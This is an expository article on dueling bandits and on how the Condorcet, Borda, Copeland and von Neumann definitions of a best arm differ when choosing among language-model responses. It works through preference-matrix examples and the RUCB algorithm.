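# Dueling bandits and the choice between Condorcet and Borda winners in selecting language-model outputs

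## Learning from noisy pairwise comparisons

In machine learning, a dueling bandit is a problem in which a learner looks for the best of several options but can compare only two at a time. Each comparison returns only a winner, and repeating it may give a different result. The name adapts that of an older problem, the multi-armed bandit, which is named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In the older problem, the learner tries one option, or "arm", at a time, sees a numerical payoff, and has to balance trying new arms against choosing the one that has done best so far. Much of the feedback on language models comes from pairwise comparisons, in which a person or another model reads two answers and picks one.

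### From search rankings to duels

The dueling bandits problem comes from web search. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) describes how a search engine could learn from its users' behaviour. Clicks are plentiful, but they measure a ranking's quality badly because people tend to click on the higher results whatever their relevance. Nobody knows how to turn clicks reliably into a score for a ranking, such as 5.6. Clicks can still indicate which of two rankings served the user better if the engine mixes their results into a single list, a technique known as interleaving.

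*The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues (conference version 2009, journal version 2012), studies the case of a fixed number K of options. Its example is an intranet search system newly installed for a customer. The system comes with K retrieval functions, one of which suits the customer's documents best, and every query answered with a worse one is a small loss. Asking for comparisons makes sense beyond search too, because people are generally better at choosing coherently between two things than at placing each on a numerical scale, as Bengs, Haddenhorst and Hüllermeier (2023) note in *Identifying Copeland Winners in Dueling Bandits with Indifferences*.

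The options are called arms, and one noisy comparison of two arms is a duel. In each round the learner picks two arms, i and j, observes which one wins, and uses all the results so far to pick the next pair. It may also pair an arm with itself. The probabilities P(i beats j) for every pair form the preference matrix, which the learner never sees. The two entries for a pair add up to one, so if i beats j with probability 0.6, then j beats i with probability 0.4. The entry for an arm against itself is 0.5. The standard model also assumes that the matrix stays the same over time and that each duel is independent of the others. Saying simply that i "beats" j means that P(i beats j) is above 0.5, and the gap is the amount by which it exceeds 0.5. *Beat the Mean Bandit* (Yue and Joachims, 2011) printed a real preference matrix, written as gaps, for six retrieval functions compared in interleaving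 experiments.

A duel may also end in a tie. In *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) describe the usual remedy, which is to give each arm half a point. On average, this is the same as picking the winner by coin toss. Bengs and colleagues instead treat indifference as a third outcome with its own probability.

The learner estimates an entry of the matrix by the share of duels that i has won against j. Yue and colleagues put an interval around this observed share with a half-width of √(log(1/δ)/t), where t is the number of duels so far and δ is the tolerated chance of error. The learner can declare a winner once the interval no longer contains one half. With δ at 5 percent, and an observed share equal to the true one, a pair at 0.9 needs about 19 duels and a pair at 0.6 about 300. The number of duels grows with the inverse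 square of the gap from one half, so a pair with a quarter of the gap needs sixteen times as many. Sixteen arms make 120 pairs, and a learner that settled every pair this way could easily need tens of thousands of comparisons, which is why it helps to choose the pairs carefully.

### What a probability of 0.6 stands for

A matrix entry of 0.6 can mean that one unsure judge would pick i over j six times out of ten, or that six people in ten firmly prefer i and the other four just as firmly prefer j. Yue and Joachims use the second meaning in their search example, where the entry is the fraction of users who prefer one set of results to the other.

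If a newly drawn person judges each duel, the learner cannot tell whether each labeller wavers or the labellers are divided, since both produce the same sequence of wins and losses. Agreement between labellers does not help either, because its rate is the same in both cases. *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Saha and colleagues, 2026) cites the labellers whom Ouyang and colleagues employed in 2022 to compare language-model outputs, who agreed with each other on about 73 percent of comparisons. If all pairs were equally contested, that rate would correspond to an entry of about 0.84 in the preference matrix, since two independent draws would then agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or about 0.73. Telling the two cases apart requires asking the same person to judge the same pair more than once.

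*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) searches existing preference datasets for semantically similar prompt-response pairs whose annotator scores differ by at least 15 points. It finds that such inconsistencies are routine for the typical annotator, not limited to a careless few. Because the items are similar but not identical, some of the differences may be reasonable, so the result is evidence that judges are inconsistent but not a clean measurement of how inconsistent they are. By contrast, *Hidden Consensus* (2026) draws on research that traces disagreement to ambiguous text, subjective interpretation and differing values. Preferences in PRISM, a dataset it cites with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, were subjective and dependent on context. Real data very probably contain both inconsistent judgments and genuine disagreement.

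More duels average out the noise of a single unsure judge, and returning the favoured arm then serves that judge as well as anything can. In a population split 60–40, more duels only measure the split more precisely, and four people in ten still receive the arm they like less. A population's preferences can also form a cycle even when each member has a consistent ranking, as *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) points out.

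### Regret and identification

A learner's goal has to be defined in terms of a best arm. People can disagree about which arm is best because pairwise preferences may not form a ranking. For now, suppose that one arm, b, beats all the others and that everyone accepts it as best.

One possible goal is to minimize regret while learning. Regret is the accumulated loss from playing arms other than the best arm, b, and there are several ways to measure it because each round involves two arms. For example, if the learner plays i against j, and b would beat i with probability 0.9 and j with probability 0.6, their gaps to b are 0.4 and 0.1, the amounts by which those probabilities exceed 0.5.

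| Charge for the round | Value here | Name in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two gaps | 0.5 | strong regret in Yue and colleagues |
| Larger gap | 0.4 | strong regret in Busa-Fekete and colleagues |
| Mean of the two gaps | 0.25 | average regret |
| Smaller gap | 0.1 | weak regret |

Papers disagree about what "strong" regret means, which makes them harder to compare but does no harm, because the first three measures never differ by more than a factor of two. Weak regret can differ from them by much more. *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret* (Chen and Frazier, 2017) studies a learner that incurs no regret in any round where b is one of the two arms, so it can keep b as one arm and explore with the other without adding regret. That suits a service whose users can ignore the worse of two offers. Where the worse offer takes up the user's time or does harm, average regret is the more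 accurate measure. Average regret is zero only when b duels itself, which gives the learner no information and so is suitable once it has nothing left to learn.

The other goal is best-arm identification, in which only the learner's final choice of arm matters. Usually the learner decides when to stop, and it tries to use as few duels as possible while keeping the probability of a wrong choice at or below δ. In a variant, the number of duels is fixed in advance and the learner tries to make the probability of error small. In both versions, a duel between two bad arms counts the same as a duel between two good ones.

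The two goals overlap. A learner can first identify an arm and then play it against itself for the rest of the T rounds, as Yue and colleagues proposed. If it sets its chance of error at 1/T, the expected regret from a wrong identification stays below a constant, however long the run. But the goals can favor different duels. Suppose that b beats i with probability 0.51, while a mediocre arm j beats i with probability 0.9. A learner that wants to show that i does not beat every other arm needs roughly 1,600 times fewer duels against j than against b, if it can find j. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026) build an identification method on comparisons of this sort in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*. A learner that minimizes regret has to weigh the saving in duels against the regret it incurs each time it plays j.

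### Assumptions that save comparisons

Without any structure, one entry of the preference matrix carries no information about another. Most of the early algorithms therefore assume some. The strongest common assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each arm a single score r and makes the probability of winning depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j)))

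The probability that one response beats another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of about 0.41 gives 0.6, and a lead of about 2.2 gives 0.9. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents the model as the canonical basis for reward models, the networks that learn to score responses from human comparisons. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation of human preferences.

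The model describes sixteen arms with fifteen score differences instead of 120 separate probabilities, and it can predict duels that never took place. If A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.6, the model implies that A beats C with probability 0.69. It also rules out cyclic preferences, because it ranks all the arms by a single score.

Strong stochastic transitivity asks for less. It supposes that the arms have an order, and that whenever i stands above j and j above k,

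P(i beats k) ≥ max{P(i beats j), P(j beats k)}

In words, a duel is never less lopsided when the two arms are further apart in the order. For A, B and C above, this means A must beat C with a probability of at least 0.6. Every Bradley–Terry matrix satisfies the condition, as do many other matrices.

Strong transitivity can fail even when the arms have a clear order. Deb and colleagues give an example with three arms in which the first beats the second with probability 0.55 and the third with probability 0.80, while the second beats the third with probability 0.95. Strong transitivity would require the first arm to beat the third with probability at least 0.95. The example also makes it less obvious which arm to call best. The first arm is the Condorcet winner because it beats both rivals, but the second is the Borda winner because it wins 70 percent of its duels on average, compared with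 67.5 percent for the first. The two winners can therefore differ even without a cycle, if another arm beats the weakest arm by a large enough margin.

### Language-model responses as arms

When dueling bandits are applied to language models, the preference matrix has to depend on the question, because what makes a good answer does too. Dudík and colleagues had already extended the problem to include a context, such as a description of a web user, that the learner observes before choosing a pair. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this contextual version to language models. The prompt is the context, the possible responses are the arms, and a human annotator or, in many systems, another language model decides the duel. Each prompt thus has its own preference matrix over a set of possible responses far too large to list, and the learner sees only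 the responses that some model has sampled.

Arms can be prompts or models as well as responses. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) uses alternative prompts for the same task as arms and looks for the one whose outputs win. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) uses whole language models, and the assumption that all duels cost the same then fails, because a response from a large model can be much more expensive than one from a small model. In the two tasks that follow, an arm is one response to one prompt.

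Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt from a language model, the base policy, and returns one of them without changing the model. In the common form that Lambert describes, a reward model scores each response and the system returns the top scorer, which takes n scores and no duels. Lambert adds that the "Pro" tiers of chat services, which spend extra computation on a query, often use related techniques. If the judge can only compare responses with each other, picking one becomes a best-arm identification problem, because the user sees only the final choice. *Duel-Evolve* (2026) sets up its search over outputs in these terms. The candidate outputs are the arms, a language model is the noisy judge, and Bradley–Terry scores pool the results of a limited budget of comparisons.

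In online preference optimization, the model samples responses to a prompt during training, a judge compares two of them, and an update makes responses like the winner more probable and responses like the loser less probable. The updated model then generates the next pair. Offline methods train on a fixed set of comparisons collected beforehand. Many methods of both kinds use a learned reward. Some systems fall between the two and use bandit rules only to gather the data. For example, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) includes dueling-bandit methods among its ways of choosing which two responses to each prompt go to the annotator.

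Whether regret is the right measure for online training depends on who judges the outputs. Liu and colleagues consider it the right measure when a deployed chatbot occasionally asks a user to choose between two answers, because both answers should be good. They distinguish this from training with paid annotators, where a bad response costs no more to label than a good one and the aim is a good final model with as little labelling as possible. Choosing pairs deliberately helps with that aim. On a summarization task, with a preference model standing in for the human judge, their active selection method reached the same win rates with fewer queries than training on pairs sampled directly from the current model.

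The two tasks also differ in whether the set of arms is fixed. In best-of-n, the pool of responses is complete before the first duel and stays the same until the system picks one. In online training, every update changes which responses the model is likely to produce, and therefore which opponents a response will face. A response that won most of its duels early in training may win far fewer later, even if the judges' preferences have not changed.

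## Four definitions of the best option

Choosing a best arm from a preference matrix is much like choosing the winner of an election in which voters compare the candidates two at a time. In eighteenth-century France, the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda proposed rival ways to choose that winner, and research on dueling bandits uses both. It also uses two later definitions, a count of majority wins that Copeland proposed in 1951 and a randomized winner from game theory. All four agree when one arm is far ahead of the rest. Two small matrices, one with a clear order and one with a cycle, are enough to show how they differ.

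### The formulas

Below, P(i, j) is short for P(i beats j), and K is the number of arms. A Condorcet winner is an arm c that beats every other arm:

P(c, j) > 1/2 for every j ≠ c

No matrix has two of them, since each would have to beat the other. Some matrices have none.

The Copeland score of an arm is the number of other arms it beats, whatever the margins:

Copeland(i) = the number of arms j ≠ i with P(i, j) > 1/2

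A Copeland winner is an arm that beats the most rivals. At least one always exists, though several arms may tie. A Condorcet winner beats all K − 1 rivals, and every other arm loses to it, so it is always the only Copeland winner. Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues chose this definition in *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) as a simple extension of Condorcet's to matrices with no Condorcet winner.

The Borda score of an arm is its average probability of winning:

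Borda(i) = (sum of P(i, j) over all j ≠ i) / (K − 1)

The Borda score of arm i is the chance that it beats an opponent drawn at random from the other arms, and the Borda winner is the arm with the highest score. In an election with ranked ballots, this amounts to giving a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. The K scores average one half because every duel has one winner and one loser. A Condorcet winner beats every other arm more than half the time, so its Borda score is above one half, but another arm's may be higher. An arm that loses to every other arm more than half the time scores below one half, so it cannot be the Borda winner.

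Giving each rival the same weight in the random draw is a choice. A different opponent distribution, or mix of rivals, can produce a different winner from the same preferences. The Condorcet and Copeland definitions don't require choosing a distribution, although the Copeland score does depend on which arms are in the pool.

A von Neumann winner is a probability distribution p over the arms, such that an arm drawn from p wins at least half its duels against any fixed opponent:

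sum of p(i) · P(i, j) over all i ≥ 1/2 for every j

Dudík and colleagues brought this definition to dueling bandits. Voting theorists already knew it as the maximal lottery. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace it to Kreweras and Fishburn and note that other researchers have rediscovered it several times since.

Such a distribution exists for every preference matrix. The proof uses a game in which two players each secretly name an arm, the two arms duel, and the player whose arm wins takes the round. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that this game has a value, a winning probability that the first player can guarantee by randomizing and that the second player can stop the first from exceeding. Both players have the same options, so neither has an advantage and the value is one half. A strategy that guarantees one half is a von Neumann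 winner. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to play each option a third of the time.

### An order without agreement

In the four-response example, A narrowly beats B, C and D, while B beats C and D by a wide margin.

| | against A | against B | against C | against D | Arms beaten | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 3 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2 | 0.75 |
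| C | 0.45 | 0.10 | – | 0.50 | 0 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 | – | 0 | 0.35 |

A is the Condorcet winner and therefore the Copeland winner. The von Neumann winner puts probability one on A, as it does on the Condorcet winner of any matrix that has one (proved below). B is the Borda winner, with a score of (0.45 + 0.90 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.75.

As in the three-arm example from Deb and colleagues, the Condorcet and Borda winners differ even though the arms have an order. Here A is first, B is second, and C and D are tied for last. The matrix satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that if i beats or ties j, and j beats or ties k, then i beats or ties k. Saad and colleagues note that this condition gives the arms an order, ties aside, with a Condorcet winner at the top. It does not limit the size of the margins, and the disagreement between Condorcet and Borda comes entirely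 from the margins.

The matrix in the table could come from a population in which 55 percent of people rank A first and 45 percent rank it last. In each group, 90 percent put B above both C and D, 10 percent put B below both, and opinion on C and D is evenly divided. B is then in the top two for 90 percent of people and last for about 6 percent, so A looks like the divisive choice and B like the compromise. But one unsure judge could produce the same numbers, in which case A would be hard to compare with the others rather than divisive.

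Disagreements like this can arise without extreme numbers. *Combinatorial Pure Exploration for Dueling Bandits* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which each arm is a team of candidates assigned to positions, and a duel between two teams averages the results over the positions. One team beats every other and has a Borda score of 0.615, but a different team has the highest Borda score, 0.64.

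### A cycle

In the three-response cycle, A beats B easily, B beats C, and C beats A.

| | against A | against B | against C | Arms beaten | Borda score | von Neumann weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.65 | 1/6 |
| B | 0.10 | – | 0.60 | 1 | 0.35 | 1/6 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.40 | – | 1 | 0.50 | 2/3 |

There is no Condorcet winner, and the three Copeland scores are equal. A is the Borda winner on the strength of its one large victory. The von Neumann winner is a mixture in which C appears two times out of three, and its chance of winning against each fixed opponent is:

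- against A: 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.1 + 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.5
- against B: 1/6 × 0.9 + 1/6 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.5
- against C: 1/6 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.5

The weights must make the mixture's gains and losses balance against each option. Against A, C does better than even by 0.1 and B does worse by 0.4, so the mixture needs four times as much C as B. Against C, B does better than even by 0.1 and A does worse by 0.1, so A and B need equal weights. The ratio of A to B to C is therefore 1 : 1 : 4, and no other mixture satisfies all three conditions.

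C gets most of the weight despite its average Borda score because the definition rewards an arm for being hard to exploit. An opponent who expects A can choose C and win 60 percent of the time, and one who expects B can choose A and win 90 percent. No arm beats the mixture more than half the time. However, the mixture also wins only half its duels against a randomly chosen arm, whereas A beats a randomly chosen rival 65 percent of the time. How much the guarantee is worth depends on whether anyone can choose the opposing arm.

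### Copies of a response

Now suppose the pool contains several identical copies of C. Nobody's opinion of any response has changed. Each copy has the same chances as C against A and B, and two copies tie with each other at 0.5. With k copies of C in all, every arm has k + 1 opponents, and the Borda scores are:

- Borda(A) = (0.9 + 0.4k) / (k + 1)
- Borda(B) = (0.1 + 0.6k) / (k + 1)
- Borda(C) = 0.5 for each copy, whatever k is

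| Copies of C in the pool | Borda: A | Borda: B | Borda: each C | Arms beaten: A | Arms beaten: B | Arms beaten: each C | von Neumann weight on all copies of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2/3 |

Each extra copy of C pulls A's average down towards 0.4 and B's up towards 0.6. With four copies, all the Borda scores tie, and with five, B wins, although it came last when the pool held a single C. The Copeland winner changes sooner, because one extra copy of C gives B a second victory and makes it the sole winner. A single duplicate can make any of the three responses the Copeland winner, because copying an arm gives another victory to whichever arm beats it. A second B would make A the winner, and a second A would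 make C the winner.

The von Neumann winner is unaffected. The copies together keep a weight of 2/3, and any split between them works because each copy has the same chance of beating any given opponent.

Dudík and colleagues make this argument and consider the instability a major drawback of the Copeland score. Their example has three arms in a cycle, each of which beats every arm outside the cycle. They duplicate one of the three and compute the Copeland scores under three conventions for ties: counting only the arms beaten, counting the arms beaten or tied, and subtracting losses from wins. Under all three, one of the original winners no longer wins. In the cycle above, however, the convention slightly changes the result. If ties count as much as wins, B shares first place with the copies of C instead of holding it alone.

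When there is a Condorcet winner, adding copies of other arms cannot change the Copeland winner, because an arm that beats everything in the pool also beats any copy of its rivals. If the Condorcet winner itself has a copy, the two share first place. Copies can, however, change the Borda winner. In the four-response example, C and D are copies of each other, with identical rows. If the pool held only A and B, A would be the Borda winner, with a score of 0.55 to B's 0.45. Adding the weak response C raises B's score to 0.675, and adding its copy D raises it to 0.75.

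*Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) finds the same weakness when it tests voting rules on real rankings from figure skating and group deliberations. Clones changed the result more often under Borda than under instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places in each round, or Ranked Pairs, which builds an order from the largest majorities down.

Duplicates matter for language models because a model often samples several near-copies of its most probable answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) argues that reward models trained with Bradley–Terry may be similarly sensitive to duplicates, a concern that has prompted work on clone-robust reward learning. Whether this sensitivity is a fault depends on what the copies represent. If a response will face five opponents like C for every one like A, the average should count C five times.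 If the copies are an accident of sampling, one could group equivalent responses and give each group a fixed weight, but someone must then decide which responses are equivalent.

### When the definitions agree

A Condorcet winner is always the unique von Neumann winner, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let c be the Condorcet winner. Playing c every time wins at least half the duels against any opponent, so it satisfies the definition. Now take any other mixture p, which must give some weight to arms other than c, and let it face c. Its chance of winning is

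p(c) × 1/2 + sum of p(j) · P(j, c) over all j ≠ c

P(j, c) is below one half for every arm j other than c, and at least one of these arms has positive weight, so the mixture beats c with probability below one half and cannot be a von Neumann winner.

The Borda winner needs an extra assumption. Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, prove that a Condorcet winner also has the highest Borda score under strong stochastic transitivity, by which a duel is never less lopsided when the two arms are further apart in the order. Compare c with any other arm i, one opponent j at a time:

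- If i beats or ties j, then c beats i and i at least ties j, so strong transitivity gives P(c, j) ≥ P(i, j).
- If i loses to j, then P(c, j) > 1/2 > P(i, j), because c beats everyone.
- In their duel with each other, P(c, i) > 1/2 > P(i, c).

So c does at least as well as i against every common opponent and beats i in their duel, which makes c's average higher than i's.

Every Bradley–Terry matrix satisfies strong transitivity, so if a single arm has the highest Bradley–Terry score, all four definitions select it. Anyone who believes the model therefore doesn't need to choose between the definitions. They disagree in the four-response example, where strong transitivity fails. A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.90, so strong transitivity would require A to beat C with probability at least 0.90, but A beats C with probability only 0.55.

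Real matrices often break the condition too. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2013) reports that strong transitivity failed in every search-ranking problem in its experiments. Some algorithms use a relaxed version, which multiplies the gap between the best arm and a weaker one by a factor γ before comparing it with the other two gaps. Strong transitivity is the case γ = 1. The four-response example needs γ = 8, because A's gap over C is 0.05 and B's gap over C is 0.40. According to the same paper, an algorithm given too small a γ can choose the Borda winner instead of the Condorcet winner it is meant to find.

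### Averages against majorities

Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, argue for Borda with a deliberately extreme example. Arm c beats every other arm with probability 0.51. Arm b loses to c with probability 0.51 but always beats the rest. They argue that if the arms were t-shirt designs and customers chose between them in each duel, b should clearly win. With ten designs, b has a Borda score of about 0.94 and c has 0.51.

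They add that the Borda winner is more robust to errors in estimating the matrix. If each pair of designs were compared 100 times, the chance that c would come out ahead of all nine rivals is only about one in 250, so c would almost never be identified as the Condorcet winner. The estimate of b's average would have little error. Akash and colleagues repeat both points in favour of Borda. But a Borda winner is also hard to confirm when the top averages are close, just as a Condorcet winner is when its own duels are close. In the cycle with four copies of C, all the Borda scores are equal, so the smallest error determines which arm appears to win.

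Zoghi and colleagues, by contrast, argue that if one option is preferred to every alternative, there is good reason to insist on choosing it. The Copeland and von Neumann definitions always select such an option, but the Borda definition may not. The argument is persuasive when the majorities are large, but much less so when the preference for c over b is only 0.51. However, the t-shirt example also has a weakness, because b owes its high average to eight designs that lose to it every time. Without those eight, c would have the higher average, even though no customer had changed their mind about b or c. A Condorcet winner remains the Condorcet winner no matter how many of its rivals are removed.

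A defender of Borda can reply that victories over weak arms are informative about quality. If judges make fewer mistakes when the difference in quality is larger, then beating C at 0.90 is evidence of higher quality than beating it at 0.55. This reasoning works well when a single scale of quality explains the duels, but less well in the four-response example, where no such scale fits. The margins there convert to Bradley–Terry score differences that put B about 2.2 above C and A only 0.2 above C, yet also put A 0.2 above B.

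Another way to compare the definitions is by how well off they leave the voters. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, assume that each voter assigns every candidate a utility between 0 and 1, and that the chance of preferring one candidate to another is the logistic function of β times the difference in utility. A larger β means less noise. They measure a voting rule by its distortion, the worst-case ratio between the average utility of the best candidate and that of the candidate chosen. With a very large number of voters, the distortion of both Borda and Copeland is at most

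β · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

however many candidates there are. At β = 5 this is about 5.1. Maximal lotteries achieve half of it, about 2.5, by an earlier result of Gölz and colleagues. The bounds for Borda and Copeland are close to the true worst cases when β is large, so this test gives Borda no advantage over Copeland, even though the Copeland score discards the margins. It does favour the randomized winner. Worst cases may of course be rare, and a rule with a poor guarantee can do well on ordinary matrices.

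Dudík and colleagues also object that a Copeland winner can lose badly to an arm with a lower score. In their example with five arms, the first three form a cycle in which each beats the next 75 percent of the time, and the von Neumann winner plays only those three, equally often. The fourth arm beats three others and has the highest Copeland and Borda scores, but it loses to the first arm 75 percent of the time. The von Neumann winner beats the fourth arm about 52 percent of the time.

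The von Neumann winner can also be unstable, because a small change in the mix of users can shift much of its weight. Khalaf and colleagues show this with two groups of users comparing three models. Within each group, every duel splits 80–20. English speakers prefer model 1 to both others and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, which makes a cycle. If English speakers are 51 percent of the users, model 1 is the Condorcet winner and gets all the weight. If they are 49 percent, models 1 and 3 each get about 49.5 percent and model 2 gets the remaining 1 percent. This two-point change moves almost half the weight to model 3, which loses to model 2 by 80 to 20. The Borda scores hardly change, with model 1 falling from 0.653 to 0.647 and staying well ahead. Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust version of the lottery, which maximizes the worst-case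 winning probability over a range of plausible populations.

### How often the winners coincide

Zoghi and colleagues measured how often the definitions agree on preference matrices from web search. Their arms were 136 rankers from a Microsoft dataset, each of which orders documents by a single feature, such as PageRank. They ran 400,000 interleaved comparisons for every pair, simulating clicks from expert judgments of each document's relevance. They then drew 10,000 random subsets of the rankers for each subset size and computed the winners for each subset.

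| Pair of definitions | Matrices in which the winners overlap |
|---|---|
| Copeland and von Neumann | 99.94% |
| von Neumann and Borda | 77.66% |
| Copeland and Borda | 51.49% |

The choice between the two majority-based definitions hardly matters on these matrices, while the choice between Copeland and Borda changes the winner about half the time. The figures for the von Neumann winner overstate agreement, because any arm with positive weight counts as an overlap. The three-response cycle, for example, would count as agreement with Borda because all three responses have some weight. The effect is limited because von Neumann winners in this dataset usually give weight to only a few arms. Dudík and colleagues examined more than a million matrices drawn from the dataset and found that most von Neumann winners put weight on one arm or three, and none on more than five.

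The percentages also depend on how the simulated users behave. The simulation imitates people researching a broad topic, who keep reading after they have found a good result. The full set of 136 rankers has no Condorcet winner under this click model, but it does have one under either of two other standard click models. All the subsets also come from the same large matrix, so 10,000 draws of each size are much less varied than 10,000 independent problems would be. Preferences between language-model responses may form cycles at quite a different rate, which needs to be measured separately.

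## Finding Condorcet and Copeland winners

Finding a Condorcet winner usually takes far fewer comparisons than determining which arm wins in every pair, because one clear defeat by another arm rules an arm out. A Copeland winner can lose to some arms, so one defeat isn't enough to rule an arm out.

### Relative Upper Confidence Bound

*Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* adapts a standard method for ordinary bandits, which gives each arm the benefit of the doubt and plays the one that looks best on that generous reading. The dueling version, RUCB, applies the same optimism to pairs. In round t, its optimistic estimate of P(i beats j) is

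u(i, j) = (wins of i over j) / N + √(α ln t / N)

where N is the number of duels between i and j so far and α is a constant above one half. The added term, or bonus, shrinks as a pair accumulates duels and grows slowly while the pair sits idle. A pair with no duels has an estimate above one, and an arm against itself has 0.5. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the optimistic estimates for every pair.
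2. Choose a candidate. An arm could still be the Condorcet winner if its optimistic estimate is at least one half against every rival. RUCB draws one such arm at random, or any arm at all if none qualifies.
3. Choose the challenger, which is the arm with the highest optimistic estimate against the candidate.
4. Hold the duel and update the tally.

Step 2 uses optimistic estimates of the candidate's chances of winning, while step 3 uses optimistic estimates of its rivals' chances against it. A candidate is therefore compared with itself only when every rival's optimistic estimate against it has fallen below one half. If that candidate is the true winner, the round adds no regret.

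In the four-response example, A beats B, C and D with probability 0.55, and B beats C and D with probability 0.90. Suppose 100 duels produced the following tallies, which are close to the true probabilities. The estimates use α = 0.51, as in the paper's experiments.

| Pair | Duels | Wins | Optimistic estimate for the first arm | Optimistic estimate for the second arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20 | 11–9 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
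| A and C | 15 | 8–7 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| A and D | 15 | 8–7 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| B and C | 20 | 18–2 | 1.24 | 0.44 |
| B and D | 20 | 18–2 | 1.24 | 0.44 |
| C and D | 10 | 5–5 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The next three rounds could go like this:

- **Round 101.** C and D cannot be candidates, because even their optimistic estimates against B are below one half. The draw between A and B picks A. Its strongest challengers are C and D at 0.86, and the tie falls to C. A wins, which lowers C's estimate against A to 0.82.
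- **Round 102.** The draw picks B. Only A has an estimate above one half against B, so A is the challenger. A wins, and B's estimate against A drops from 0.79 to 0.76.
- **Round 103.** The draw picks A again. D is now the strongest challenger, at 0.86.

After 20 duels each against B, C and D are out of contention, but not permanently. If B and C never met again, the growing bonus would make C a possible candidate again in round 531. B would then be C's strongest challenger, and one more win for B would rule C out again. Ruling out B takes much longer because only A beats it, and by a narrow margin. If the observed shares match the true ones, B drops out after about 1,650 duels against A, at around round 3,300.

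The 2013 preprint of *Relative Upper Confidence Bound* bounds the number of duels for each pair separately, which gives a regret bound that grows as K² log T. In the version published in 2014, RUCB also keeps track of a favourite arm. When only one possible winner remains, RUCB marks it as the favourite and then picks it half the time for as long as it stays in contention. Once the favourite is the true winner, it duels every couple of rounds on average until every rival's estimate against it is below one half. The winner has only K − 1 rivals and needs on the order of log T duels with each, so the regret grows as K log T.

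RUCB assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists, and it doesn't need the number of rounds in advance. The earlier Beat the Mean algorithm requires γ, the factor by which the matrix departs from strong transitivity, as an input, and its regret bound contains γ to the seventh power. In the search-ranking problems tested in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound*, γ was 4.85 with 16 rankers and 47.3 with 64. The seventh power of 47.3 is over 500 billion, so the bound is almost uninformative there. Over 4.5 million rounds, RUCB accumulated less than half the regret of Condorcet SAVAGE, an older algorithm that compares random pairs and discards clear losers.

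### One opponent is enough

How much further could a better algorithm reduce the regret? Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, answered this for long runs. Their bound uses a measure of how quickly duels reveal that a pair is not evenly matched:

d(p) = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))

It is zero at p = 0.5 and grows as p moves away from one half. Consider a learner whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every matrix with a Condorcet winner. To rule out arm i through duels with an arm j that beats it, this learner needs about log T / d(P(i, j)) of them. Each duel adds the mean of the two arms' gaps to the winner. The cheapest opponent for each inferior arm then gives the lower bound:

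regret ≥ log T × sum over inferior arms i of the smallest value of (gap of i + gap of j) / (2 · d(P(i, j)))

The smallest value is over the arms j that beat i. In the four-response example with T equal to one million, the costs are:

| Arm to rule out | Opponent | Duels | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | about 2,760 | 69 |
| C or D | A | about 2,760 each | 69 each |
| C or D | B | about 38 each | 1.9 each |

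Using B to rule out C and D brings the total regret to about 73, compared with 207 when using A to rule out all three. A duel between B and C adds twice as much regret as one between A and C, but the learner needs only 1/73 as many.

The sum has K − 1 terms, one for each inferior arm, so the bound grows as K log T. Finding the better arm in all K(K − 1)/2 pairs would lead to regret on the order of K² log T. Komiyama and colleagues also prove that the bound stays the same if the learner knows in advance that the arms form an order.

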